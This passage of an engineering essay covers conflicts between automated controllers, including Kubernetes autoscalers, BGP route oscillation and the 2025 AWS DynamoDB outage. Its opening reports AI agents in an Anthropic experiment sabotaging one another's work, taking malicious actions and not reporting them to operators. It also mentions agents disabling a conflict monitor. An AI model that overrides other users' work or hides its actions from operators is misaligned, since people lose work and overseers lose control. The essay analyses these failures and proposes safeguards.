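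That choice is easier if someone has stated a priority, for example that the platform team's request outranks the others. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists fragmented authority as a recurring cause of conflict between agents. It suggests that agents submit proposals for using a shared resource, then settle them through direct negotiation, a mediator or a fixed procedure. In Anthropic's runs, the agents acted first and invented their procedure afterwards, when the Rust agent already knew which rules would suit it. A rule written before anyone knows who will benefit is harder to tailor to one agent's interests.

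A priority also has to be explicit, because models don't reliably point out that two instructions conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models up to five mutually exclusive instructions in each of 1,080 scenarios. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. When the instructions arrived in separate messages, the models followed the first in only 23% to 63% of cases. Among replies that settled on one of two instructions, at most 2.9% flagged the conflict or hedged. The team searched for typical phrases to find these replies, so it may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

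Laddha and colleagues studied a single model reading contradictory text, with no rival agent. Their study is still relevant to preventing a dispute by passing all three users' requests to one agent. That agent would have no one to sabotage, but it might choose Go because that request came first and never mention that the other two users had asked for something else.

The last measure is to give agents a way to contact a human. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a human developer in the same position would message a colleague, and that the agents didn't report their malicious actions to operators afterwards. His account is too sweeping, since Anthropic describes agents apologizing and asking for human help. But those agents asked for help only after they had understood the conflict, often after they had done the damage, and the older models seldom understood it.

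An operator can have a separate program detect conflicts and alert people, rather than depend on the agents' judgement. The essay on the truces argues that contradictory instructions and repeated overwrites should halt the work and return the decision to people. Repeated overwrites are easy to count, as the quick reversals between Wikipedia's bots showed. The program could pause all three agents and notify their users once the backend had changed language three times in an hour. It would work the same way for Sonnet 4.6 as for Mythos 5, provided the agents had no permission to turn it off.

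## Autoscalers and the effect of delay

The agents in Anthropic's experiment undid each other's work because their users had asked for different things. An autoscaler can undo its own work even when it is the only controller, because the servers it requests take time to start.

The standard autoscaler in Kubernetes is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which changes the number of copies of a program as demand rises and falls. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it runs every 15 seconds by default, compares a measurement such as average processor use with a target, and applies the formula

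desired copies = ceiling(current copies × measured value / target value)

where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies run at 90% processor use and the target is 75%. The formula gives 50 × 90 / 75 = 60, so the autoscaler starts ten more. The same work spread over 60 copies takes up 75% of each, which is the target.

This works only if the measurement reflects everything the autoscaler has requested so far. While the ten new copies are still starting, the other 50 remain at 90%.

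### Overshoot

Suppose a site suddenly needs 10 more servers. A simple autoscaler adds 5 servers a minute while the load is too high, and each server takes 4 minutes to start.

| Minute | Servers ordered | Total ordered | Extra servers running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| 7 | 0 | 25 | 20 |
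| 8 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

At minute 4 the first five servers start, but the site is still five servers short, so the autoscaler orders another five. At minute 5 the site has enough and the autoscaler stops ordering, but 15 unnecessary servers are still on their way.

The outcome then depends on how quickly removals take effect. If the autoscaler removes 5 servers a minute and the measured load responds at once, it discards surplus servers as they arrive and settles at 10 extra. If removals also take 4 minutes, perhaps because each server first finishes the requests it has accepted, the autoscaler removes too many. By the time the load is back on target, it has ordered 30 removals, which leave the site with 5 fewer servers than it started with. It then starts ordering servers again, returns to 25 extra, and repeats the cycle every 14 minutes, although demand hasn't changed since the start.

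### Overshoot in production

Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies' software, had an outage of this kind on 25 August 2026. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026), a blog post based on the company's report, traces it to two autoscalers working in series. One sets the number of pods, and the other requests machines for them to run on.

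At 22:44 UTC, a software release at Buildkite took up all the spare room on its existing machines just as a group of background workers was scaling up. The workers' new pods had to wait for new machines. Waiting pods do no work, so the metrics that had triggered the scaling didn't improve, and the pod autoscaler requested even more pods. Buildkite had set a high limit on the number of pods to avoid running short of capacity, and planned to lower it later.

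When the machines arrived, a large number of pods started at once. Buildkite's programs find each other through an internal address service called CoreDNS, which has to track every pod that starts. CoreDNS ran at a fixed size, with no autoscaler, and it failed. Engineers paused releases and gave CoreDNS more copies and memory, and service returned to normal at 23:16. Surfing Complexity points out that most load tests send extra traffic to a system that is already running steadily. A test that suddenly started many copies of one service might have exposed this weakness.

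A second outage, on 9 September, had a different cause. Buildkite (2026) explains that each new pod opened connections to Redis, a shared in-memory database that accepts at most 65,000 connections per node. When connection failures slowed requests, the autoscaler doubled the number of pods within a minute. The new pods' connections pushed several Redis nodes to the limit, which slowed requests further and triggered more pods. The number of pods levelled off at its maximum, about five times the starting number, and then fell. At 20:02 a routine release added pods and set off the loop again.

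Here the autoscaler's action made its own measurement worse, so the loop gain was above 1, as with the two booksellers. Reacting more slowly delays such a climb but doesn't reverse it. Buildkite made its autoscaler less sensitive, but it also increased its Redis capacity by a third and began reviewing its limits so that growth in pods could no longer exceed the available connections.

An autoscaler can also reverse direction when two of its measurements conflict. Slack scales its web servers on processor use and on the share of worker threads that are busy (each thread handles one request at a time). On 4 January 2021, an overloaded network at its cloud provider left threads waiting for replies. Waiting uses little processor time, so processor use fell and the autoscaler removed servers. But waiting threads also count as busy, so as the network got worse, the autoscaler tried to add 1,200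 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. Pacific time. Several engineers lost their connections while investigating the problem because the autoscaler had removed the servers they were logged in to.

When a Kubernetes autoscaler has several measurements, it calculates a number of copies from each and uses the largest. Under this rule, Slack's autoscaler would not have removed servers when processor use fell, as long as enough threads were busy to justify keeping them. However, one misleadingly high measurement is enough to keep unneeded copies running.

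Overshoot is often harmless. In April 2022, a failure at GitLab's cloud provider made most requests fail for about two minutes. GitLab's *2022-04-06* (2022) records that the number of pods then rose to about 50% above its earlier level and was back to normal ten minutes after the rise began. None of these four systems kept swinging at regular intervals like the simple rule above, which lacks the safeguards of real autoscalers.

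### Two scalers reading the same percentage

Kubernetes also has a Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which changes the size of each pod instead of the number of pods. A pod's configuration includes a request, the amount of processor time and memory that Kubernetes reserves for it. According to Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler raises or lowers this request based on past use, either by replacing the pod or by resizing it while it runs.

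The horizontal and vertical autoscalers interfere because the horizontal autoscaler measures processor use as a percentage of the processor request. If the vertical autoscaler doubles the request, the percentage halves, even though the program is as busy as before.

Suppose a service needs 6 processors' worth of work in total. The vertical autoscaler reserves twice what each copy uses, so that use is always 50% of the request, while the horizontal autoscaler has a target of 75%. Starting from ten copies, they act in turn:

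| Round | Copies | Processors used per copy | Processors reserved per copy | Copies after horizontal scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 2 |

The decline stops at two copies only because the formula rounds up. The service reserves 12 processors throughout, so the decline saves no resources, but a crash of one copy now removes half the capacity instead of a tenth. If the vertical autoscaler left less spare capacity than the horizontal one aims for, for example by sizing copies for 90% use when the horizontal target is 75%, the service would instead split into more and more small copies.

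*Known limitations*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation, therefore warns that the vertical autoscaler "should not be used" with the horizontal one "on the same resource metric", meaning processor use or memory. It allows using both on different metrics, for example memory for the vertical autoscaler and processor use for the horizontal one.

The documentation of Attune, a small resizing tool for Kubernetes, calls this loop a "death spiral". According to the documentation, Attune avoids the problem by resizing pods without a restart, so the percentage is up to date immediately. That removes a delay, but the loop in the table occurs without any delay, because its two targets can't both be met, like those of the heater and cooler with crossed settings.

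### Cures and their costs

The simplest fix is a tolerance band, a range around the target in which the autoscaler does nothing. Kubernetes ignores deviations of up to 10% by default, so with a target of 75% it leaves the number of copies unchanged between 67.5% and 82.5%. This prevents constant small corrections, but it can leave a service short of copies indefinitely. *KEP-4951*, a Kubernetes design proposal for adjustable tolerances, describes a case where 100 copies carry 7% too much load. The formula gives 107 copies, but the autoscaler adds none. A band also doesn't prevent the overshoot in the first table, because the load stays far outside any reasonable band until too many servers are on order.

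Autoscalers can also wait before removing capacity. Kubernetes uses the highest number of copies it has calculated in the past five minutes, so it removes nothing during a brief lull. Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* gives the example of removing at most ten machines in any 20 minutes. When a new spike arrives, the machines still running can serve it while new ones start. The drawback is idle capacity after every peak. With a one-minute peak every ten minutes, a five-minute wait keeps the service at its peak size for about six minutes out of ten.

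By default, Kubernetes doesn't wait before adding copies. Every 15 seconds it may double their number or add four, whichever adds more. This makes sense if a shortage turns visitors away while a surplus only wastes money, but in both of Buildkite's outages the surplus caused the damage. After the September outage, Buildkite lengthened its waiting period for scaling up, which also slows its response to real surges. In the first table, waiting five minutes between orders would prevent the overshoot, but the tenth server would start at minute 9 instead of minute 5.

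An autoscaler can avoid these extra orders by counting capacity that is already on order. The simple autoscaler would then order five servers at minute 0 and five at minute 1, and stop. All ten would be running at minute 5, as before, without the 15 extra. Similarly, when Kubernetes scales up on processor use, it treats copies that are still starting as 0% busy. In the earlier example, 50 copies at 90% and 10 at 0% average exactly 75%, so it orders no more. If it assumed that all 60 were 90% busy, the next three checks would raise the number of copies to 72, 87 and 105 within 45 seconds. The manual describes this allowance only for processor use, so a service that scales on queue length may need its own way to count copies that are still starting.

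An autoscaler that counts servers as soon as it orders them can include some that never start working. During Slack's outage, the program that sets up new servers was also overloaded, and most of the servers ordered never became usable. They still counted toward the group's maximum size, so the autoscaler reached its limit while Slack was short of working servers, and engineers had to remove the broken ones.

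When two controllers affect each other, engineers can make one much slower, so that the fast one settles between the slow one's moves and the slow one responds to a steady result. Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, recommends changing the number of copies for short-term fluctuations and their size for longer trends. However, the slow controller reacts late when conditions change quickly. Slowing one controller also doesn't reconcile incompatible targets. If the vertical autoscaler in the second table acted once a day, the service would still shrink to two copies, but over most of a week, which would at least give someone time to notice.

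*Towards Self-Improving Hybrid Elasticity Control of Cloud-Based Software Systems* (Baruwal Chhetri, Forkan and colleagues, 2020) combines three control loops. The first orders servers each hour from a forecast. The second responds to small surges within a minute or so by switching off optional features, such as product recommendations in an online shop. The third orders extra servers only when demand stays well above the forecast. The second loop has almost no delay because it doesn't have to start servers, but customers get a plainer page. A fourth loop was meant to keep the other three consistent, but the team set it by hand, and they tested the design only in simulation.

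### One controller sets the target of the next

Engineers at Hewlett-Packard found a way to connect controllers that had been interfering with each other. In 2008, Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, in *No “Power” Struggles*, studied five kinds of power manager that companies could already buy for their data centres:

- An efficiency controller slows a server's processor when there is little work.
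- A server manager slows the processor when the server exceeds its power budget.
- An enclosure manager divides a power budget among the servers in one case.
- A group manager does the same for a rack or a whole data centre.
- A virtual machine controller packs work onto fewer servers and turns off the rest.

The server manager and the efficiency controller both set the processor's speed. If a server draws too much power, the server manager slows the processor, but the efficiency controller can then speed it up again because there is plenty of work. The server may then overheat. The virtual machine controller can make this worse if it treats the slowed server as having spare capacity and moves more work onto it.

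In the coordinated design, only the efficiency controller sets the processor's speed, which it adjusts to keep the processor busy for a target share of the time, normally 75%. When the server draws too much power, the server manager raises that target. The efficiency controller then slows the processor, because a slower processor is busy for more of the time. The enclosure and group managers also send the server manager a power budget, and it applies the lower of that budget and its own. The virtual machine controller treats the budgets as limits and receives reports when a server exceeds them. It also corrects its measure of how busy a processor is for the processor's speed, because a processor that is fully busy at 533 MHz does only about as much work as one that is 53% busy at 1 GHz.

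The outer controllers also act less often. The efficiency controller acts at every time step, the server manager every 5 steps, the enclosure manager every 25, the group manager every 50 and the virtual machine controller every 500. The team proved that the innermost loop settles as long as its gain stays below 1 divided by the target share. At a target of 75% that limit is 1.33, and it falls toward 1 as the server manager raises the target toward 100%. The team used a gain of 0.8, which is below the limit over that whole range.

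The study simulated 180 servers using activity records from nine companies, and compared the coordinated design with the same five managers working independently. The table shows the results for two types of server. It includes both figures where the paper gives two.

| Server type | Arrangement | Power saved | Performance lost | Server budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A | Coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
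| Blade A | Independent | 72% | 12% | 7% or 8% |
| Server B | Coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Server B | Independent | 60% or 63% | 19% | 1% |

Coordination clearly protected performance, but it saved less power, and on Server B it led to more budget violations. Its advantage grew when the team tightened the budgets. Under the strictest budgets, independent managers on Blade A violated server budgets 28% of the time, compared with 2% for coordinated managers. The most direct evidence of danger came from one real server in the team's laboratory, which overheated under sustained heavy load when its efficiency controller and server manager ran independently.

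The team also tried a simpler fix, which apparently let both managers request a speed and always applied the slower one. That removed the budget violations in the simulation, but performance still fell by 13% on Blade A and 19% on Server B. Like the rule Sultana and colleagues used for their mobile network programs, the fix determined which request took effect on the shared setting, but it didn't change the virtual machine controller, which could still pack too much work onto a slowed server.

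Changing how often most of the managers acted had little effect on the results. This suggests that the links between the managers mattered more than the exact ratio of their speeds. However, the team's general argument for stability relies on the managers acting at different speeds.

### Agents that take minutes to decide

An agent adds its own thinking time to the delay. Suppose a site is 10 servers short, servers take 4 minutes to start, and an agent takes 3 minutes to read the load, reason about it and place an order. If the agent starts again after each order and responds only to the latest reading, it finds the site 10 servers short at minutes 0, 3 and 6, because the first servers it ordered don't start until minute 7. It orders 30 servers in total.

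A single agent should be able to avoid this, because its earlier orders are still in its context. But three agents that share a service can make the same mistake if each reads the load once and orders ten. The tool that reports the load could prevent this by also listing every order that hasn't arrived yet, whoever placed it.

By Bechhoefer's approximation, a controller that reads a slow-responding system every five minutes can tolerate only a twentieth of the gain of one that reads it every 15 seconds. An agent should therefore make smaller corrections or wait until its last one has taken effect. The scaling tool can enforce the wait by refusing new orders until the servers already ordered have started and a fresh measurement is available. If the agent takes 3 minutes to reason and the servers take 4 minutes to start, the agent can make about eight attempts an hour, which is slow in an emergency.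 Using a formula to estimate the whole shortfall and ordering that many servers at once would then be much better than adding five at a time.

The power study suggests keeping the agent out of the fast loop. An agent could review a service every hour and adjust the autoscaler's target, while the autoscaler continues to choose the number of copies every 15 seconds. The agent's slowness would then do little harm, because the autoscaler would handle any surge between reviews. But a badly chosen target would stay in force until the next review. Raghavendra and colleagues' rule of obeying the lower of two budgets offers some protection against this. If a person set a limit based on what the databases and address services behind the copies can handle, and the autoscaler used the lower of that limit and the agent's, the agent could reduce the maximum number of copies but never raise it above the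 person's limit. A minimum set by a person would prevent the agent from reducing the number of copies too far.

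## Internet routers whose preferences cannot all be satisfied

Each network on the internet chooses its own routes, and the networks' preferences can conflict even when each is reasonable. With some sets of preferences, at least one network would switch routes whatever the current arrangement. Better timing doesn't solve this problem, although it does settle an autoscaler that overshoots because of delay.

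### How networks choose routes

The internet consists of thousands of networks run separately by internet providers, companies, universities and others. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, along with the list of networks that traffic will cross to get there. Each neighbour decides whether to use that path and whether to pass the announcement on with its own name added to the list. When a path stops working, the network that announced it sends a withdrawal. Networks reject any path that already includes them, so announcements can't loop.

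A router often has several paths to the same addresses. Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, reduce the choice between them to three rules. The router takes the path with the highest "local preference", a number that the network's operator sets. If two paths tie, it takes the one that crosses fewer networks, and if they still tie, the one through the lowest-numbered neighbour. Operators keep their preferences private and can base them on anything, including price. Routing based on distance alone always settles, but BGP routing may not settle because local preference can override distance.

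### Three networks and one destination

In Griffin and Wilfong's example, BAD GADGET, networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination D and links to each other. A prefers to reach D through B, B through C, and C through A, but only when that neighbour is using its own direct link. Otherwise, each network prefers its own direct link to the longer route through the neighbour.

Suppose all three start with their direct links, and one network at a time reconsiders:

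| Step | Who changes | A's path | B's path | C's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A | through B | direct | direct |
| 2 | B | through B | through C | direct |
| 3 | A | direct | through C | direct |
| 4 | C | direct | through C | through A |
| 5 | B | direct | direct | through A |
| 6 | A | through B | direct | through A |
| 7 | C | through B | direct | direct |

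Step 7 restores the arrangement of step 1, so the cycle repeats every six changes.

No other order of moves would help. A goes through B exactly when B goes direct, and the same holds for B with C and for C with A. If A goes direct, C goes through A, so B goes direct, and A should then go through B. If A goes through B, B must be going direct, so C goes through A, which requires A to go direct. Both cases lead to a contradiction, even though every router follows its rules correctly.

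Data still reaches D at every step in the table, but the three networks constantly send updates, which other networks have to process and may pass on. If all three stop using their direct links at the same moment, A sends its traffic to B, B to C and C back to A, and nothing arrives until they change routes again.

If only two networks prefer each other's path, they can reach a stable arrangement in which one uses its direct path and the other goes through it. They keep switching only if they always act simultaneously, which Griffin and Wilfong consider unlikely to last.

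BAD GADGET looks contrived, so Griffin and Wilfong also describe a more plausible case called SURPRISE. Three networks reach a popular web portal through a fast fourth network. If its own link to the fast network fails, each plans to go through a neighbour, assuming that the neighbour's link will still work. Overworked administrators haven't revised one of these backup policies since a link was upgraded. Routing is stable until the fast network loses its connection to the portal. All three networks then switch to their backup policies at once, the only remaining route to the portal is through a poor-quality network, and their preferences form BAD GADGET. As with Datadog's routing rules, the existing conflict had no effect until something else changed.

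Even if every policy were public, checking them for conflicts would be hard. Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a set of policies has a stable outcome is NP-complete, even for one destination. No known algorithm for such a problem solves every case in time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size.

*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) shows that a conflict between routing policies requires a dispute wheel, a ring of networks with incompatible preferences for paths through one another. If the policies contain no dispute wheel, exactly one stable set of routes exists, and the paper's simplified model of BGP always finds it. If they contain one, the outcome can depend on timing. In an example called NAUGHTY GADGET, a stable set of routes exists, but the routers can keep switching routes for any length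 of time before they reach it.

### Flapping on the real internet

Engineers say that a route is flapping when it keeps changing. AfNOG's *Route Flap Damping*, training material for African network operators, counts a withdrawal followed by a new announcement as one flap. Conflicting policies are one possible cause. *Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1998) describes another, in leased lines whose modems take their timing from two different clocks. As the clocks drift apart, the line alternates between working normally and corrupting data, and the router repeatedly reports it as down and then up. BAD GADGET has no such fault for a technician to repair, but Griffin and Wilfong point out that its flapping looks the same from outside.

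Labovitz and colleagues recorded BGP messages for nine months at five American exchange points, where networks connect to each other. The routing tables listed about 45,000 blocks of addresses, but routers at the core of the internet exchanged three to six million updates a day. Most of the updates were redundant. One provider announced 259 blocks in a day and sent 2.4 million withdrawals, covering 14,112 blocks. This happened partly because one manufacturer's routers kept no record of which routes they had announced to each neighbour, so they withdrew routes they had never announced. The team thought this accounted for only a small share of the excess. However, according to a summary of their follow-up study published by CAIDA, an internet measurement group, total updates fell by a factor of about ten after manufacturers changed their software.

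So most of this traffic came from neither policy conflicts nor broken lines. Labovitz and colleagues knew of no working network in which conflicting policies had caused lasting oscillation.

Flapping could still do serious damage, because routers of the time had slow processors. An overloaded router stopped sending the regular messages that showed it was running, so its neighbours marked it as down and announced other paths. When it recovered, it exchanged its full routing table with every neighbour again, which could overload more routers. Labovitz and colleagues report that several such "route flap storms" in one year caused long outages for several million customers.

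Routing is more stable today than its growth would suggest. *BGP updates in 2025* (2026), a report from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, counts 1.2 million address blocks under IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. From APNIC's vantage point, withdrawals have stayed at roughly 20,000 a day for most of the past 15 years, while the number of blocks has quadrupled. An unstable route takes 20 to 50 seconds on average to settle. In December 2025, fewer than 5% of the unstable blocks caused half of all updates, and some of these blocks did so for weeks at a time. In the 1990s, Labovitz and colleagues found that no small group of routes dominated, so the pattern has changed, although the totals aren't comparable because the earlier ones came from exchange points with many networks.

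APNIC thinks much of today's instability comes from networks working out which of several possible paths to use, a problem similar to BAD GADGET but milder. It infers this from the routing updates, without having seen the private policies behind them. About 70% of IPv4 updates change the path somewhere along its length, and changes to the network that owns the addresses are the rarest kind.

APNIC suggests that a timer probably explains the low number of updates. A router typically waits 27 to 30 seconds between announcements and then sends only the latest state of each route, so its neighbours receive no updates about any switching in between. The timer also slows recovery after a failure.

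Stable totals can also hide a problem. In IPv6, the newer address system, the share of address blocks updated each day rose from 10% to 20% at the start of 2018 and stayed high until late 2022. APNIC suspects that one of the connections it used for measurement was oscillating. Few users would have noticed, because applications switch to IPv4 when IPv6 fails.

### Flap damping

In the 1990s, engineers responded to flapping with route flap damping, which makes a router ignore a route that changes too often. The router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. On Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a changed path adds 500, and a new announcement after a withdrawal adds nothing, so a full flap costs 1,000. The score halves every 15 minutes. When it exceeds 2,000 the router suppresses the route, and when it falls below 750 the router uses the route again. The suppression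 therefore lasts

minutes = 15 × log₂(penalty / 750)

up to a maximum of an hour. Three flaps in immediate succession give a penalty of 3,000, which is four times 750, so the score has to halve twice and the route disappears for 30 minutes. If the flaps come two minutes apart, some of the penalty decays in between. The score goes from 1,000 to 1,912 and then to 2,743, and the suppression lasts 28 minutes.

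Damping suits a faulty line, because other networks stop receiving updates about it until it has been stable for a while. Damping can't settle BAD GADGET, because each network still has the same preferences once the penalty has decayed, so the switching starts again. Griffin and Wilfong describe the result as the same oscillation in "slow motion".

### One failure counted as four

Damping also harmed routes that weren't flapping. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed how, using five routers all linked to each other. Only router 1 is linked to the destination. An outside router, X, depends on router 5 for its connection.

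When router 1 loses its link, it withdraws the route. Router 5 still has paths on file from routers 2, 3 and 4. All of them end at router 1, so they no longer work, but router 5 can't tell. These are stale reads, and it takes router 5 about a minute to use them up:

1. Router 5 tells X that it now reaches the destination through router 2.
2. After 30 seconds, it announces a path through routers 2 and 3.
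3. After another 30 seconds, it announces a path through routers 3, 4 and 2.
4. It then runs out of paths and withdraws the route.

X adds 500 points for each of the three changed paths and 1,000 for the withdrawal, for a total of slightly less than 2,500 after decay. This exceeds the threshold, so X suppresses the route for about 25 minutes. If router 1's link recovers after five minutes, X remains cut off for another 20, even though the link failed only once. European operators had recommended waiting for at least four flaps before suppressing a route, but that doesn't help here, because X counts the three path changes and the withdrawal as four flaps.

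Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers. In simulations of larger groups, withdrawing and re-announcing a route once could make it unavailable for up to an hour, compared with less than 30 seconds when damping was off. Shortening the 30-second timer to five seconds made the problem worse, because routers then announced more of the useless paths.

The team proposed counting route changes more selectively. A router searching for alternatives after a failure moves to successively worse paths, whereas a flapping route keeps alternating between better and worse. Ignoring runs of changes in one direction removed the false alarms in every network layout the team tried. Pei, Massey and Zhang later found that ordinary damping works as intended only when a route flaps persistently, and that damping delays recovery when a route flaps a few times.

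Many operators turned damping off. RIPE, a forum for European network operators, warned that common settings could do more harm than good. It later accepted damping with different settings, based on measurements that also led to an internet standard, *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014). At the router measured, 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages in one week. The standard therefore raises the threshold to at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators, so that damping suppresses only the blocks that cause the most messages.

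The first three columns of the table come from those measurements, and the last follows from the penalty formula. A route that flaps once every *d* minutes builds up a score of at most 1,000 / (1 − 2^(−d/15)), so it can reach a given threshold only if it flaps faster than a certain rate.

| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed during the week | Reduction in updates | Steady flapping that it catches |
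|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% | more often than every 15 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% | more often than about every 4 minutes |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% | more often than about every 2 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 means that nine tenths of the blocks suppressed at the lower setting no longer are, but it loses more than half of the reduction in updates. Pelsser and colleagues nevertheless told manufacturers to keep the old defaults, to avoid disrupting existing networks. An operator who turns on damping without changing the threshold therefore gets a setting described in the standard as too aggressive.

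### An order based on who pays whom

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, prevent the oscillation instead of slowing it down. Their solution relies on the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet. Two peers, usually of similar size, carry traffic between their customers free of charge. Routes always settle if three conditions hold:

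- Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers.
- Every network passes on routes from its peers and providers only to its customers.
- No network is its own provider, directly or through a chain of other networks.

The proof fixes the networks' routes one at a time. Because payments never form a circle, one can list the networks so that every customer comes before its providers. In this order, each network that can reach the destination through a customer picks its favourite customer route. That choice depends only on routes that are already fixed, since a customer without a customer route of its own announces nothing to its provider. The remaining networks need a route from a peer or a provider. Peers offer only customer routes, which are already fixed, and working through the list in reverse order fixes each provider's route before its customers'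 routes. No choice depends on a later one, so the networks cannot form a cycle of conflicting choices. The argument also holds after any link or network fails, which rules out cases like SURPRISE.

BAD GADGET must break one of the conditions. Suppose D is a customer of A, B and C. A may prefer the path through B to its direct link only if B is also its customer. By the same reasoning, C must be B's customer and A must be C's. Then A pays C, C pays B and B pays A, so each network is indirectly its own provider.

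Networks have a financial reason to follow the first condition, because they earn money from customers and may have to pay providers. They can still rank their customer routes in any order and keep their preferences private. Gao and Rexford suggest a public registry that records only who is whose provider. A program can search it for cycles in time proportional to the number of links, which is far easier than checking complete policies.

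Nothing in BGP enforces these conditions, and one network can break them. In an example from Gao and Rexford, three networks oscillate because one of them prefers a provider's route to a customer's. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* suggests that the conditions may explain why the internet is mostly stable, since they reflect common business practice. But it adds that providers may want to depart from them, for example to offer different customers different routes. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) warns that nothing inherent in the routing system stops every network from adopting unstable settings.

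### Precedence among agents

AI agents could get into the same loop while sharing a code repository. Suppose agents A, B and C each maintain one module, and all three modules need a function that reads dates. A is told to use B's function if B has written its own, and otherwise to write one. B is told the same about C, and C about A. These are ordinary instructions for avoiding duplicate code and long chains of dependencies, but they reproduce BAD GADGET exactly. The agents would keep deleting and rewriting their functions. If all three deleted theirs at once, each module would import the function from the next and none would contain it.

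The equivalent of damping would be a pause after several rewrites in an hour, which could also have interrupted Anthropic's three agents. But it would preserve whatever arrangement existed at that moment, possibly the one with no function. It could also repeat the mistake that Mao and colleagues found, because an agent fixing a bug may edit a file a dozen times in ten minutes, testing after each edit, and a simple count would treat this as a conflict. Reversals are better evidence of conflict, as with Wikipedia's bots. But an agent rarely writes the same text twice, so a monitor should compare which module imports from which rather than the exact code.

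A fixed order removes the loop. Suppose the modules are ranked C, B, A, and each may import only from modules earlier in the list. C can't import from A, so it writes its own function. B then imports C's function, and A writes its own because B no longer has one. The rule overrides only agent C's instructions, and the arrangement is stable. At least one protocol for language-model agents also relies on a fixed order.

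Networks mostly follow the internet's order without enforcement because they profit from it, but an agent gains nothing by giving way. The operator therefore needs a tool that rejects forbidden imports, in case an agent misreads or ignores the rule. The agents' order must also contain no circles, which can easily arise when several people set priorities separately. If one manager ranks the security agent above the deployment agent, another ranks deployment above cost control, and a third ranks cost control above security, the three agents are in the same position as the routers in BAD GADGET. A program can find such a circle before the agents start if someone has written the priorities down in one place.

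## The 2025 Amazon outage: an old update overwrites a new one

The routers that Mao and colleagues studied announced one dead path after another because their information was out of date. Out-of-date information also caused a much larger failure at Amazon on 19 and 20 October 2025. The programs involved were copies of one program doing the same job, so they had no conflicting preferences.

The failure began in Amazon's northern Virginia region, in DynamoDB, a database that many of the company's other cloud services depend on. Gergely reports in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems. Some customers were affected for up to 15 hours, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explained the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.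 Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### Plans and enactors

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and the right set of addresses changes whenever Amazon adds capacity or equipment fails.

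A program called the planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists them and sets each one's share of the traffic. Three programs called enactors then apply the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They run in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

An enactor builds a complete new set of records for its plan instead of editing the existing addresses, then redirects DynamoDB's public name to the new set. The old set stays in place for a while in case an engineer wants to return to it. After applying a plan, an enactor deletes much older plans to avoid running out of space for records. DynamoDB has several public names, called endpoints, and an enactor updates them one at a time.

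Before it starts on a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. With the made-up plan numbers from Howard's talk, the failure went like this:

1. The slow enactor picks up plan 110, finds that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts work.
2. Other enactors keep getting to the endpoints first, so the slow enactor has to wait and retry. Meanwhile the planner writes many more plans.
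3. The fast enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint and starts its clean-up.
4. The slow enactor finally gets its turn at the main endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It doesn't repeat its check.
5. The fast enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so much older than plan 145.

The main endpoint now pointed to a plan that no longer existed. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's address in the region got an empty answer.

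Step 4 alone would have done little harm. Amazon's engineers had expected enactors to install slightly old plans occasionally, and the next update would have corrected the mistake. But the clean-up was built on the assumption that a plan as old as 110 could no longer be in use.

### Why the enactors could not repair it

The planner was still writing good plans, and three enactors were available to apply them, but the enactors failed because of a feature intended to make recovery easier. Whenever an enactor changes the main record, it also sets a rollback record to the plan that was active until then, so that an engineer can quickly undo a bad update. With plan 110 deleted, the enactors' code tried to point the rollback record at nothing and couldn't handle the result. Route 53 makes both changes or neither, so the whole update failed. All three enactors ran the same code, so none could install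 a new plan.

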